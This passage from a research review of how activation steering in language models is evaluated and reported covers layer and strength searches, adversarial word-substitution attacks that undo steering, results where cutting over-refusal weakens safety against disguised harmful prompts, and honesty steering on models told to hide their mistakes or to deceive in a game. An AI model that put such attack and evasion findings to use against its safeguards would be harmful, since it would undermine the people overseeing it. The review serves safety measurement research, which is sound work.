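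Tan and colleagues repeated the search over layers for the datasets with the worst results, and the best layer was almost always the one they had already used, so a poor choice of layer does not explain most of these results. Steerability was also similar in the two models (rank correlation 0.77), which suggests that it depends more on the behaviour and its dataset than on the model. This result is more favourable to the generality view than Da Silva and colleagues' comparison of models, although it covers a different method and only two models in detail.

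Billa used factual completions to study why steering fails on individual prompts. In 30% to 90% of failures, depending on the kind of fact, the prompt's activation pointed the opposite way along the steering direction. This was the most common type of failure, and Billa concludes that the model did not represent the concept for those prompts. Another 10% to 27% of failures came from prompts where the model was very sensitive to small changes in the activation. A different strength might help with some of these sensitive prompts, but it would probably not help where the model does not represent the concept.

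### Instructions around the question

An operator may build a vector with one system message and use it with another. Tan and colleagues tested this by adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the target behaviour. For a dataset about whether the model thinks people are watching it, for example, they told the model either that it believed it was being watched or that it believed it was not. They either replaced a standard system message about being helpful, honest and concise with the instruction, or put the instruction directly before the question. These four variations and the original prompt made five settings.

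They then built a vector in one setting, applied it in another, and compared it with a vector built in the second setting:

relative steerability = steerability of the transferred vector / steerability of the vector built there

The vectors were rescaled to the same length, so differences in strength cannot explain the results. In general, vectors that worked well in their own setting also worked well in others. The rank correlation between performance in the original and new settings was 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. However, steering was usually weaker in the new setting, and the vectors for several behaviours transferred poorly.

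Steering vectors tended to transfer worse when the new instruction had changed the unsteered model's answers more. This change correlated with relative steerability at −0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen, so it predicts only a small part of the loss. The pattern is still a problem for safety, because operators most need steering when a prompt pushes the model towards behaviour it would not normally show, and a vector built with a neutral system message may be weakest in those cases. A possible example is the instruction to side with humans, which removed CAA's gain on refusal in one of Ding and colleagues' models.

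Changing the task can also weaken steering. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) derived vectors for traits such as writing style from prompts that asked for the trait, then applied them while the model summarised texts and wrote emails. The traits became significantly less visible in both tasks. Steering was most reliable for traits that affect the whole structure or style of a text, and least reliable for unconventional or local traits.

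### A search for the most damaging wording

Users also word the same question differently and make typing mistakes. *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models* (Le and Le, 2026) tests such changes with three existing attack programs. TextFooler replaces words with synonyms, TextBugger mainly alters characters, and BERT-Attack uses another language model to find words that fit the context. Le and Le ran the attacks on four steering methods (the difference in means, PCA, a version of ITI and ODESteer) in five models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters, on six behaviours with 100 test questions each.

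The attacks first estimate how important each word is by deleting it and measuring how much the steered model's probability of the target answer falls. They then go through the words from most to least important, trying several replacements for each and keeping the one that lowers the probability most. They accept only replacements that keep the question's meaning similar, as measured by another model. They stop when the probability drops below 30%.

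The result reflects something close to the worst wording the program can find, not a typical one. If a random rewording had a 5% chance of making steering fail, a program that tried 50 independent rewordings would find at least one failure 92% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92). Real attacks choose words step by step and their attempts are not independent, but more attempts still make finding a failure more likely. A high attack success rate shows that damaging wordings exist and that an attacker who can see the model's probabilities can find them, but it is little evidence of how often an ordinary user would write one. Searching for the worst wording makes steering look worse than it is on typical prompts, whereas searching for the best layer makes it look better than it is.

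The attacks succeeded on most questions in nearly all combinations of model, method and behaviour. The table gives some average probabilities of the target answer, in per cent.

| Model, behaviour and method | Unsteered | Steered | Steered, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, following a religion, ODESteer | 56 | 78 | 25 |
| Qwen 3 14B, following a religion, difference in means | 81 | 88 | 23 |
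| Qwen 3 30B, conscientiousness, PCA | 94 | 94 | 14 |

In the last row, steering had not changed the average probability, yet the attack lowered it by 80 points, so the attack must have changed the answer the model would have given without steering. This problem affects most of the study, because steering raised the original probability by 5 points or more in only 32 of the 120 combinations. The programs minimise the probability of the steered answer rather than the gain from steering, and Le and Le do not report unsteered probabilities for the altered questions. The fall in probability is therefore weak evidence that steering itself is fragile.

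Their measure of directional robustness, the share of questions on which steering still raises m, is more informative because it compares the steered and unsteered model on the same altered question. The abstract gives a maximum drop of 64%, but the full results include a drop of 65 percentage points, from 93% to 28%, for the difference in means in Qwen 3 14B. The share fell by at least 20 points in 39 of the 120 combinations, 16 of them in that model. It hardly changed in most combinations in the smallest model.

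In many combinations, steering had helped on only about half of the original questions, so that share had less room to fall. Le and Le describe this rate as chance performance. Another likely explanation is that steering favoured one answer word, as in the invented example. That would help on half of the questions if "Yes" and "No" are the target equally often.

They also counted how often an attack reduced the gain from steering, and the evidence for a general weakening is mixed. In Llama 3.2 3B, attacks reduced the gain on more than 80% of questions in 18 of 24 combinations. In Qwen 3 4B, the share was below 50% in 13 of 24, and it would be about 50% if the rewording had random effects on the gain. Their conclusion that attacks reduced the gain on nearly every question therefore fits the Llama results but not the Qwen results.

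Rewording can also affect the choice of layer. Le and Le reworded the texts used to build the vectors, as an attack, then chose the layer again with LayerNavigator, which scores layers by how well they separate the contrast pairs and how consistently the pairs agree. The chosen layer moved by up to 17 positions according to the abstract, though some averages in the detailed results reach 20 or 21. The median shift was about four, which could still leave the layer within the range that works for many behaviours. But in Qwen 3 14B, the layer chosen for the difference in means was 0 to 4 positions from the best one with the original texts, depending on the behaviour, and 6 to 17 positions away with the altered texts.

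Vectors built from the altered texts recovered some of the effect lost on altered questions. They worked best with the difference in means and PCA in the medium-sized and larger models, and mostly did not reduce performance on the original questions. LayerNavigator often missed the layers where these vectors worked best, so an operator relying on it would lose part of the benefit.

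## How much the gain depends on what is measured

Steering can raise the probability a model assigns to a truthful answer without changing any answer the model gives. It can also change the model's answers to multiple-choice questions without improving its open-ended answers. Because of side effects, a steered model can be safer than the original by one reasonable definition and less safe by another.

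### Probabilities, choices and free answers

Researchers measure the effect of steering in three main ways. They record how far it shifts the probability of the target answer, count how often the model's preferred option changes, or let the model write freely and have a judge rate the text. The first two measures use the margin m, which is the log-odds of the target answer, here the true one, against the most likely false answer. The model prefers the true answer when m is above zero. The table shows four invented two-option questions on which steering adds 0.6 to the margin.

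| m without steering | m with steering | Probability of the true answer | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.4 | −1.8 | 8% → 14% | False both times |
| −0.9 | −0.3 | 29% → 43% | False both times |
| +0.3 | +0.9 | 57% → 71% | True both times |
| +1.8 | +2.4 | 86% → 92% | True both times |

The average probability of the true answer rises from 45% to 55%, but the true answer is still the most likely one on two of the four questions, as before. A study that averages probabilities, as Raj's did, would accurately report a gain of 10 percentage points, while one that counts correct answers would just as accurately report none. Users will notice no difference if the model always gives its most likely answer, but they will get true answers more often if it picks answers at random according to their probabilities.

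In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) added a difference-in-means vector at a strength that barely affected the models' predictions on neutral text. The average margin on TruthfulQA rose by 0.33 in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.60 in Qwen 3.5 9B and 0.56 in Gemma 3 12B. With a slightly different prompt template, the rise in Gemma was only 0.19. They acknowledge that they did not measure accuracy, so these shifts could have changed many answers or very few, depending on how many margins were just below zero.

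Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) set out four requirements for evaluating steering in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, when multiple-choice tests were still the norm. A test should use open-ended prompts like those the model will receive in use, account for how confident the model is in its words, allow comparisons between behaviours, and allow comparison with the unsteered model.

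Two of their examples show why the format and the model's confidence matter. In the first, they told Llama 2 7B Chat that it must never let users change it, then used contrastive activation addition (CAA) to steer it towards accepting correction. When asked to authorise a more formal tone, the model chose "Yes" if the question listed options, but without them it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation. In the second, they steered the model towards short-sighted choices, but it still said it would wait a year for a better car. Even so, words such as "immediate" and "shorter" had about 56% of the probability at the point where the model made its choice, whereas none of the unsteered model's ten most likely words there was short-sighted.

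For their main test, Pres and colleagues took 50 open-ended prompts and had GPT-4 write answers that showed each behaviour and answers that did not. They rescaled the log-likelihoods of these answers and measured how much steering raised them for the target answers and lowered them for the opposite ones. The table gives results for the quarter of answers on which the unsteered model's preference was weakest.

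| Method and target | Rise for target answers | Fall for opposite answers |
|---|---|---|
| Inference-time intervention (ITI), truthfulness | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| CAA, away from hallucination | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| CAA, accepting correction | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| CAA, preferring immediate rewards | −0.02 | 0.05 |
| CAA, towards hallucination | 0.01 | 0.02 |

ITI made truthful answers more likely and false ones less likely. CAA's effects were smaller, and steering towards immediate rewards made both kinds of answer less likely, though it slightly widened the gap between them. Pres and colleagues conclude that some interventions work less well than earlier papers reported. They also found almost no effect from a sycophancy vector, but they tested it on true and hallucinated sentences, so the result is weak evidence about sycophancy.

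The test used one model, one CAA strength and few prompts. It measured the likelihood of answers supplied by GPT-4, which is an indirect measure of what Llama would write, since Llama might never write those answers itself. The study is better evidence that multiple-choice results can mislead than of how much smaller the effects are in free text.

### Steering while the model writes

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, steering away from hallucination helped on two-option questions but not in free-text answers. Other studies of free text have found large effects, along with damage that a multiple-choice test would miss.

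*Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2026) tested steering vectors for topic, sentiment and readability in 13 models as the models summarised chats, news articles and scientific papers. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the average sentiment of news summaries rose from −0.08 to 0.20 at a steering strength of 1 and to 0.79 at a strength of 2. A prompt that asked for optimism raised it to 0.27.

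When writing summaries at strengths above about 2, the models first invented facts that suited the requested tone, then began to repeat words associated with it. A sentiment classifier counts an invented happy event as a success, so measured control can keep rising while the summary becomes less accurate.

Braun and colleagues' results for toxicity show how the test material can hide a safety gain. Steering away from toxicity made no measurable difference because the summaries already contained almost no toxic text. Steering towards it had little effect until it was strong enough to degrade the text, which suggests that safety training counteracted the vector. But this apparent resistance depended on the prompt, because a 3-billion-parameter Llama model produced toxic summaries at moderate steering strengths when the prompt also encouraged toxicity.

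In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) used system messages to tell models to hide their own past mistakes, then tried to restore honesty with steering. They compared uniform steering, which changes every token by the same amount, with two selective methods that change only tokens whose activations fall on the dishonest side of a boundary. For each method, they chose the layer and strength that gave the most honesty while keeping at least 90% of the coherence the model had with an honest system message.

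In Llama 3.3 70B, the three methods scored about 62 to 77 out of 100 for honesty on single answers, with coherence between 87 and 89. They differed more on other measures, and a single-answer test with a coherence check would not have shown most of these differences. Uniform steering damaged general ability the most and caused the most repetition in five-turn conversations. In a separate ten-turn test of compassion, coherence also declined under uniform steering but not under the selective methods.

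The selective methods also worked on tests that Herbster and colleagues had not used to build the vector. On MASK, a test of honesty under pressure, they raised honesty from 53.6% to 81.2% and 75.5%. In Among Us, a game in which impostors deceive their crewmates, steering only the impostors towards honesty raised the crewmates' win rate from 49% to 95% and 80%. Measuring the win rate doesn't require anyone to judge honesty, but the rate would also rise if steering simply made the impostors play badly.

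### Judges and cut-offs

Most studies of free text discard settings that make the model incoherent, and the coherence cut-off can decide which method looks best. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* required a coherence score of 75 out of 100, where earlier work with the same kind of judge generally used 50. It compared ways to apply two style vectors at once. In Llama 3.1 8B, making the vectors perpendicular before adding them gave an average trait score of 56.5 and a coherence score of 56.0, while averaging vectors of equal length at layer 20 gave a trait score of 49.2 and a coherence score of 87.6. The perpendicular method has the higher trait score and passes a cut-off of 50, but a cut-off of 75 excludes it. The difference in trait scores is within the margin of error, which a table listing only the best method would not show.

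In the same study, GPT-4.1-mini rated the traits from 0 to 100 when the researchers chose layers and strengths, but GPT-4o rated them on a five-point scale in the test summaries and emails. Some of the apparent loss on the new tasks may therefore come from the change of judge.

A single coherence score also misses many changes in the text. *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (Adarsh, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied CAA to 11 behaviours in three models and had another model rate 15 features of the answers, such as formality and use of evidence. Steering significantly changed the rated feature in 424 (86%) of the 495 combinations of model, behaviour and feature. Steered answers were more ambiguous in 94% of the relevant tests and more contradictory in 91%. Perplexity was a poor guide to these changes, since its correlation with any feature was at most 0.38.

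Adarsh and colleagues started with 26 features and dropped 11 because the judge did not agree well enough with a human annotator. Even for the 12 common features they kept, agreement was only moderate (an average kappa of 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They report that adding a second vector reversed an unwanted change in 78% of cases. But they tried several strengths per answer and counted a success if any of them worked, so some successes may be due to noise in the judge's ratings.

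The gain also depends on whether the measure rewards a model for declining to answer. Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards saying "I don't know" on 4,000 factual questions. They separated uncertain errors, which the model seldom repeated when asked again, from confident ones, which it usually repeated. In Gemma 3 12B, steering turned about 59 of 328 uncertain errors and 12 of 576 confident errors into abstentions. It lost 5 of 644 correct answers and corrected hardly any wrong ones.

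A truthfulness score like TruthfulQA's, which accepts "no comment" as true, would therefore count about 70 more truthful answers in these groups, even though the number of correct answers fell slightly. That score may be the better measure for a medical chatbot, but a researcher who reports only that score has not shown that the model has more correct information or gives more of it.

Limits on answer length matter too. Braun and colleagues stopped summaries after 50, 150 or 300 tokens, depending on the dataset. Such limits keep the comparison fair and save computation, but a model that starts repeating itself after the limit will look undamaged.

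### Safer by one definition, less safe by another

Steering a model to refuse fewer harmless requests can make it easier to manipulate, even if it still refuses ordinary harmful requests. Goyal and Daumé (2026) tested this in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff*, using five steering methods on four chat models. They designed each vector to preserve refusals of harmful requests, in some cases by including such refusals in the examples used to build it. They tried five steering strengths from 0.5 to 4 and chose the one with the largest gap between compliance with alarming but harmless requests and compliance with harmful ones. They then tested the models on 2,500 adversarial prompts, which disguise harmful requests to get past refusals.

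The next table shows results for Wang and colleagues' method, which makes the false-refusal vector perpendicular to the genuine refusal vector before removing it. "Safe" means that a separate model found no harmful content in the answer. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Harmless requests answered (ORBench) | Safe on ordinary harmful requests | Safe on adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
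| Llama 3.1 8B | 43 → 100 | 97 → 94 | 55 → 30 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 52 → 87 | 88 → 93 | 60 → 48 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64 → 92 | 95 → 96 | 92 → 83 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 35 → 55 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 50 |

The other methods followed the same pattern. Across all 20 combinations of model and method, safety on ordinary harmful requests changed by between −10 and +5 points, while safety on adversarial prompts always fell, by 5 to 30 points. General ability mostly held up, except with one method in Qwen. Goyal and Daumé suggest that adversarial prompts produce activations close to those of harmless requests, so steering a model towards answering harmless requests also affects how it handles disguised harmful ones. They show this overlap at one layer of Qwen, so the explanation is plausible but not established for every model.

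Whether steering made Llama 3.1 8B safer depends on how a researcher combines these scores. The table below shows four ways to average them. It also includes PHTest, a second set of harmless requests, where the share of requests the model answered rose from 84% to 93%.

| Scores averaged with equal weight | Unsteered | Steered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (ORBench) and ordinary harmful | 70 | 97 | +27 |
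| Ordinary harmful and adversarial | 76 | 62 | −14 |
| Harmless (ORBench), ordinary harmful and adversarial | 65 | 75 | +10 |
| Harmless (PHTest), ordinary harmful and adversarial | 79 | 72 | −6 |

Researchers could reasonably define safety as either distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones or avoiding harmful answers, including under attack. For the same steered model, they would report a large gain under the first definition and a clear loss under the second.

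The last two rows use the same definition and the same weights, but changing the set of harmless requests turns a gain into a loss. Llama already answered 84% of the PHTest requests, so it could gain at most 16 points there, compared with 57 on the harder ORBench requests. If the two kinds of harmful request have equal weight, steering counts as a gain when the harmless requests get more than about 20% of the total weight with ORBench, or more than about 61% with PHTest. In the same model, another method, which learns its vector by training on example answers, raised compliance by 4 points on PHTest but lowered it by 21 on ORBench.

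How to weight the three scores is a judgement that no calculation can settle. The weights depend on how often each kind of request occurs and how much harm a bad answer would do, so they differ between a public chatbot and a tool for a small team. Researchers can avoid hiding this judgement in a combined score by reporting the three scores separately.

### Combining many side effects

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) introduced SteerScope, a set of 15 measures for comparing steering methods, in *Does Steering Break Your Model*. One scores how clearly an answer expresses the target concept, and 11 measure side effects on language quality, general ability, and safety and reliability. The other three cover transfer to other languages and dependence on the training data. They tested 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The targets were 500 general concepts,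 so the safety measures capture side effects rather than intended gains.

To combine the side effects, they divide the loss on each measure by that measure's range and take the average:

D = (1/11) Σ (loss on measure j / range of measure j)

Every activation steering method that expressed the concepts more strongly than a written prompt also had a larger D. For instance, the A-PSR method raised concept expression by 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 2 in the 9B model, with a D of 0.12. It beat prompting on concept expression and on a combined score for expression, relevance and fluency, so a comparison based only on those two scores would have favored it.

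A D of 0.12 could mean that all 11 measures fell by 12% of their range, or that two fell by 66% and the rest stayed the same. A drop in refusals of harmless requests can also offset an increase in harmful answers. By this formula, the changes in Goyal and Daumé's Llama model on ordinary harmful and harmless requests would count as a net improvement, and the loss on adversarial prompts would appear only if the test included such prompts.

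The details of each test also matter. Yang and colleagues measured truthfulness with two-option questions. They judged safety on at most 150 tokens of each answer, so they would have missed harmful content that came later; the limit for maths was 1,024. They also applied all single-layer methods at layer 20, which is late in the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B and may have put some methods at a disadvantage. The finding that prompting had the better balance is therefore best supported for these concepts and settings.

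In their language test, the side effects were larger outside English, although the intended effect was the same. They steered Gemma 2 2B with a difference-in-means vector, using one fixed strength for prompts in English and in four other languages. Concept expression rose by 0.31 points in both cases. But relevance fell by 0.27 points in English and 0.61 in the other languages, and fluency fell by 0.26 and 0.58. Measured by concept expression alone, the vector worked equally well in the other languages, but its gain in the combined score was only 46% of the gain in English.

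## How to report the choices behind a steering result

Readers can judge a reported gain only if they know how the researchers found the setting behind it and how the other settings performed. Papers often leave this out. *Show Your Work* (2019) surveyed 50 randomly chosen papers from a language-technology conference and found that 74% gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number of settings tried and 8% gave the range searched.

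### What readers need to know

| What to report | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Every option tried, including failed runs | The best of many options owes more to luck than the best of a few |
| The rule for choosing the setting | A rule that limits side effects can pick a different setting from one that looks only at the safety score |
| The data used to choose it | The chosen setting's score on those questions is probably too high |
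| The operating point, fixed before the final test | Adjusting it after the test turns the test into more tuning |
| Relative strength, as well as α | The same α can be weak at one layer and overwhelming at another |
| The full grid of results | It reveals whether the settings next to the best one also work |
| The median and spread beside the best result | They show how far the best result stands above the rest |
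| The share of settings that help | It separates a broad effect from a narrow one, if readers can also see which settings were on the list |
| Control directions | Any strong push may change a model's answers |
| Side effects | A gain on one test can come with a loss on another |

Reporting the full grid matters because, as Ding and colleagues observe, some methods' effects rise and fall irregularly with strength, producing isolated peaks that are unsafe to rely on.

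Control directions can change the measured size of a gain as well as the confidence in it. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered an OLMo model towards and away from story events labelled "social". At a strength of 16, a random direction lowered the frequency of these events by 6.6 points. Compared with the unsteered model, steering towards them added about 17 points and steering away removed about 24. Compared with the random direction, steering towards them added about 24 points and steering away removed about 18, so the choice of baseline determines whether steering towards or away looks more effective. The study used only one random direction, and another might have had a different effect. Luo and colleagues also recommend reporting how closely controls made from shuffled labels align with the steering vector, which takes no extra model runs.

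Side-effect tests can miss damage if they differ too much from the target task. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, studied a small Llama model that accepted almost every inference. It agreed that if Alice is a friend of Bob, Bob is a friend of Alice, but also that if Alice is married to Bob, Alice is married to Alice. Steering raised its accuracy on invalid inferences from 0% to 100%, with no side effects when they applied the vector only to those questions. When they also applied it to valid inferences, accuracy on these fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the vector mostly pushed the model to answer "contradiction". A trivia test would have missed this because "contradiction" is never one of its answers. Researchers should therefore include a test that has the same possible answers as the target task and that the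 unsteered model already does well on, such as harmless requests when the vector increases refusal.

### Fixing choices in advance

In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) argues that researchers should preregister behavioural experiments on language models by publishing their hypotheses, methods and planned analyses beforehand. Vaccaro sorts the researcher's choices into seven groups: the model, the software around it, the prompts, the experimental design, the processing of answers, the statistical analysis and the selection of results to report. Steering also requires choosing the contrast pairs, the layer, the strength and which tokens to steer.

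To show how much these choices can matter, Vaccaro tested whether an irrelevant number biases a model's numerical estimates, as it does people's. He ran the test under 2,430 specifications, which combined nine models, five questions and several ways to word and score the task. Some specifications showed a stronger bias than is typical in people, some showed none and some showed a bias in the opposite direction. Part of this spread probably reflects real differences between models and questions, but a researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented their shared result as a robust finding.

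Researchers who follow Vaccaro's template fix the exact model version, the generation settings, the full text of the prompts, the main outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting it. If they use a model to grade the answers, they also fix its version and instructions. They decide beforehand how to handle refusals and unreadable answers, and they disclose how many prompts and models they tried in pilot work. They can report analyses they think of later if they label them exploratory. A surprising result from such an analysis needs testing on fresh data.

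Bell and Kampman suggest registering the tuning procedure when researchers can't predict the settings. A steering researcher can't know the best layer in advance, but can register the search grid, the selection rule, the limit on side effects and the final test. Vaccaro also allows staged plans with rules for what to do after each stage. One useful rule would be to extend the range of strengths whenever the best one lies at its edge, as it did in more than half of the choices in SteeringSafety.

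Some economists object that preregistration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes it easier to search through many specifications unnoticed. Publishing the code doesn't solve this, because it reproduces the final analysis and leaves out the abandoned ones. A researcher can also explore first and register whatever worked. Disclosing pilot work discourages this, though a dishonest researcher can lie about what they tried.

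Preregistration is most useful for choices that a test on fresh questions does not check, such as which judge, side effects and models to report. For example, because Gringras registered a plan, readers could see that the early keyword scoring departed from it.

### The best result to expect from a given amount of tuning

On the tuning view, a steering method deserves credit for its best setting, but readers still need to know how much searching it took to find. The expected best score from *Show Your Work* reports both when plotted as a curve against n, the number of random settings tried. Suppose a researcher has scored B settings and sorted the scores from lowest, x₁, to highest, x_B. The chance that all n picks come from the i lowest is (i/B)ⁿ, so the expected best score is

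E(n) = Σ xᵢ [(i/B)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/B)ⁿ]

Suppose four settings have gains of 0, 2, 4 and 12 points. The expected gain from one random try is their average, 4.5 points. With two tries, the probabilities that the best gain is 0, 2, 4 or 12 are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, so the expected best is 6.9. With four tries it is 9.3, which is still below 12 because, under the formula, the same setting can come up more than once. If every try has to use a different setting, the expected best is 7.7 with two tries and 12 with four.

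Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) compared both versions in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, using scores from a random sample of a larger set of settings. The version that allows repeats tends to give estimates that are too low, but it had a smaller average squared error and led to fewer wrong conclusions about which of two models was better. If researchers have run a whole grid, the version without repeats is exact for anyone who tries n different settings from it.

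The steeper the curve, the more a method's success depends on searching for good settings. In one example in *Show Your Work*, a simple classifier was a better choice than a neural network for anyone trying fewer than 10 settings, but a worse one for anyone trying more. The curve can also reveal tuning that a paper didn't report. Matching the published score of one question-answering model took an expected 55 tries and 18 days of computing.

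Leaving poor layers off the list raises the curve without improving the method, so researchers need to publish the list too. The curve also uses validation scores, so it cannot replace a test of the chosen setting on new questions. A curve based on a small sample can mislead. In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) drew two samples of 25 settings from the same search. One model overtook the other in the curves from one sample but not in those from the other. The researchers propose drawing confidence bands around each curve.

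### Making the grid affordable

Testing 110 settings on 500 questions takes 55,000 answers for one behaviour in one model. A broad check for side effects can require more answers. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) describes one that took about 128,000 answers per model, each scored on 67 behaviours.

Researchers who can't afford every specification can run a random sample. With 95% confidence, the share of specifications below any given gain differs from the share in the sample by at most

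ε = √(ln 40 / 2n)

where n is the number of specifications sampled. This bound, which Lourie and colleagues use for one type of confidence band, holds for all gains at once. For 48 specifications it is 20 percentage points, and four times as many halve it. A sample of 48 therefore gives a rough picture of the median and of the share that help. It is less suited to finding a narrow peak, since it has only a 38% chance of including any of the best 1%.

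Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, used the first 48 settings of a search to forecast how it would progress, then checked the forecast against 1,024 settings. In the neural network training they studied, scores near the best setting followed a simple curve. Nobody appears to have checked whether this is also true of steering.

Another way to save computation is to search in stages. *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-time Stiefel Activation Steering* (2026) compared all layers on 10% of each dataset and used the best one for further experiments. A first stage like this should also vary the strength, because the best layer can depend on it. The paper should report the results of this stage.

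Software can reduce the work of testing many settings. *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM toolkit that runs a steering method over a list or grid of settings and plots the target score against answer quality. In the paper's example, a method that increases a model's attention to its instructions worked best at strengths of about 10 to 15. At higher strengths, both answer quality and instruction-following declined.

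### Multiverse analyses run by AI agents

AI agents can now do much of the analyst's work. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) used them to reassess ten papers on economics, finance and information systems from a management journal. One agent listed the possible choices. A second rejected invalid options and set the significance test before any agent had seen an estimate. A third wrote and ran the code, and a fourth checked it. The ten analyses contained 1,755 specifications. Each analysis cost $28 to $96, and the median agent time was about three hours.

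The main result kept its direction in at least 64% of specifications for nine of the ten papers, but it kept both its direction and its significance in more than half of the specifications for only two. For two other papers, no specification kept both. Five papers contained a specific claim of robustness that their own data did not support. One such claim was that the level at which the researchers grouped their data for the significance test made no difference, but the main results lost significance when the agents changed that level.

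A conclusion can hold across many specifications and still be unsound. In one paper, 91 of 192 specifications supported the conclusion, but 90 of those 91 also showed an "effect" before the treatment happened. A multiverse analysis of steering could have the same weakness if every specification used a test that gives higher scores to answers beginning with "No".

The agents' verdicts also depended on which options they listed. When Gao and Xiao repeated the work with another company's model, six of the ten overall verdicts agreed. For one paper, the first set of agents adjusted every specification for an existing trend, and the conclusion held in 10% of them. The second set never proposed that adjustment, and the conclusion held in 46% of its specifications. Gao and Xiao therefore recommend combining lists from several models. People may still need to add options, because none of the 150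 agents in a pilot used an approach that 58% of human teams had chosen in a similar study.

This approach will cost more for steering because Gao and Xiao's agents reanalysed existing data, whereas each new layer, strength or set of contrast pairs requires running the model again. Agents could still list the options and write and check the code, so computing would be the main expense.

### Displaying the results and correcting for multiple tests

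A specification curve is hard to read with more than about a hundred specifications. Simonsohn and colleagues ran 1,728 for the hurricane study but plotted only 250, 50 from the extremes and 200 chosen at random. A density plot, which shows how common each result is, can include any number of specifications, but it doesn't show which choices produced each result.

Linde and colleagues propose a tree instead. An algorithm divides the specifications into two groups by whichever choice best separates high results from low ones, then divides each group in the same way. Finally, it removes the less important branches, for example by keeping just enough to explain 90% of the variation. For a smaller version of the hurricane analysis with 144 specifications, the tree had ten groups, and only one combination of four choices consistently gave negative estimates. A tree can also reveal interactions,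 such as a strength that works only at early layers. The tree leaves out unimportant choices, so the paper needs a separate table of all the options. When layer and strength are the main choices, a simple table with layers as rows and strengths as columns may be clearer than any of these plots.

Whether researchers need to correct for multiple tests depends on the claim. If they test one fixed setting once on new questions, they don't need to correct for the search that found it. If they make a claim about the whole grid, they need a single test of the curve against shuffled labels. If they report which of several behaviours, models or strengths had a significant effect, they should correct for the number of tests. Holm's method multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. No adjusted value can be lower than the one before it. For example,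 p-values of 0.004, 0.02 and 0.04 become 0.012, 0.04 and 0.04.

This correction changed a result in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*. At a strength of 4, the 95% intervals for steering in both directions excluded zero, but the adjusted p-values were 0.055, just above the significance threshold. The researchers corrected within each of the six strengths but not across them, so they call the full sweep descriptive.

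The correction also affects how many control directions a study needs. With 100 controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101. Luo and colleagues compared their vector with three kinds of control. With 100 of each kind, their smallest possible adjusted p-value would have been 3/101, or about 0.03, above their threshold of 0.01. They calculated that they needed at least 299 controls of each kind and used 320.

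### A model results paragraph

The following study is invented. The table shows the percentage-point gain in honest answers on the validation questions for contrast pairs A and B at three relative strengths. A dagger marks settings that exceeded the study's perplexity limit.

| Layer | A, 0.1 | A, 0.2 | A, 0.4 | B, 0.1 | B, 0.2 | B, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | −1 | −6† | 0 | −2 | −8† |
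| 10 | +2 | +5 | +3 | +1 | +4 | +1 |
| 14 | +4 | +9 | +7 | +3 | +8 | +4 |
| 18 | +3 | +6 | +2 | +2 | +5 | −1 |
| 22 | +1 | +1 | −3 | 0 | +1 | −4 |

> We steered an 8-billion-parameter chat model towards honesty, and registered 30 settings, the selection rule and the final test in advance. Among settings that raised perplexity on ordinary text by at most 10%, we chose the one with the largest gain on 500 validation questions. It used layer 14, contrast pairs A and a relative strength of 0.2 (α = 1.6). On 1,000 new questions, honest answers rose from 60.2% to 67.8%, a gain of 7.6 points (95% interval 5.3 to 9.9). Steering made 108 dishonest answers honest and 32 honest answers dishonest. Across the 30 settings, the median gain was 1.5 points, the middle half of the gains ran from 0 to 4, and 20 settings helped. The expected best validation gain was 1.6 points after one random try, 5.9 after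 five and 7.4 after ten. On the new questions, none of 99 random vectors of equal length matched the steering vector's gain, and one of 99 label-shuffled vectors did (p = 0.02 for both after Holm's correction). That vector was nearly parallel to the steering vector (cosine similarity 0.93). Accuracy on school maths fell from 49% to 46%, and refusals of harmless requests rose from 8% to 11%. After seeing the results for all 30 settings, we also tried layer 12, which gained 10 points on the validation questions. This result is exploratory, and we have not tested it on new questions.

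Readers who saw only the headline gain of 7.6 points could not tell that all six settings at layer 14 helped or that none at layer 6 did. The complete grid took 15,000 steered answers, while the 198 control vectors took 198,000. Researchers short of computing time would save far more by testing the controls on fewer questions than by leaving settings out of the grid.
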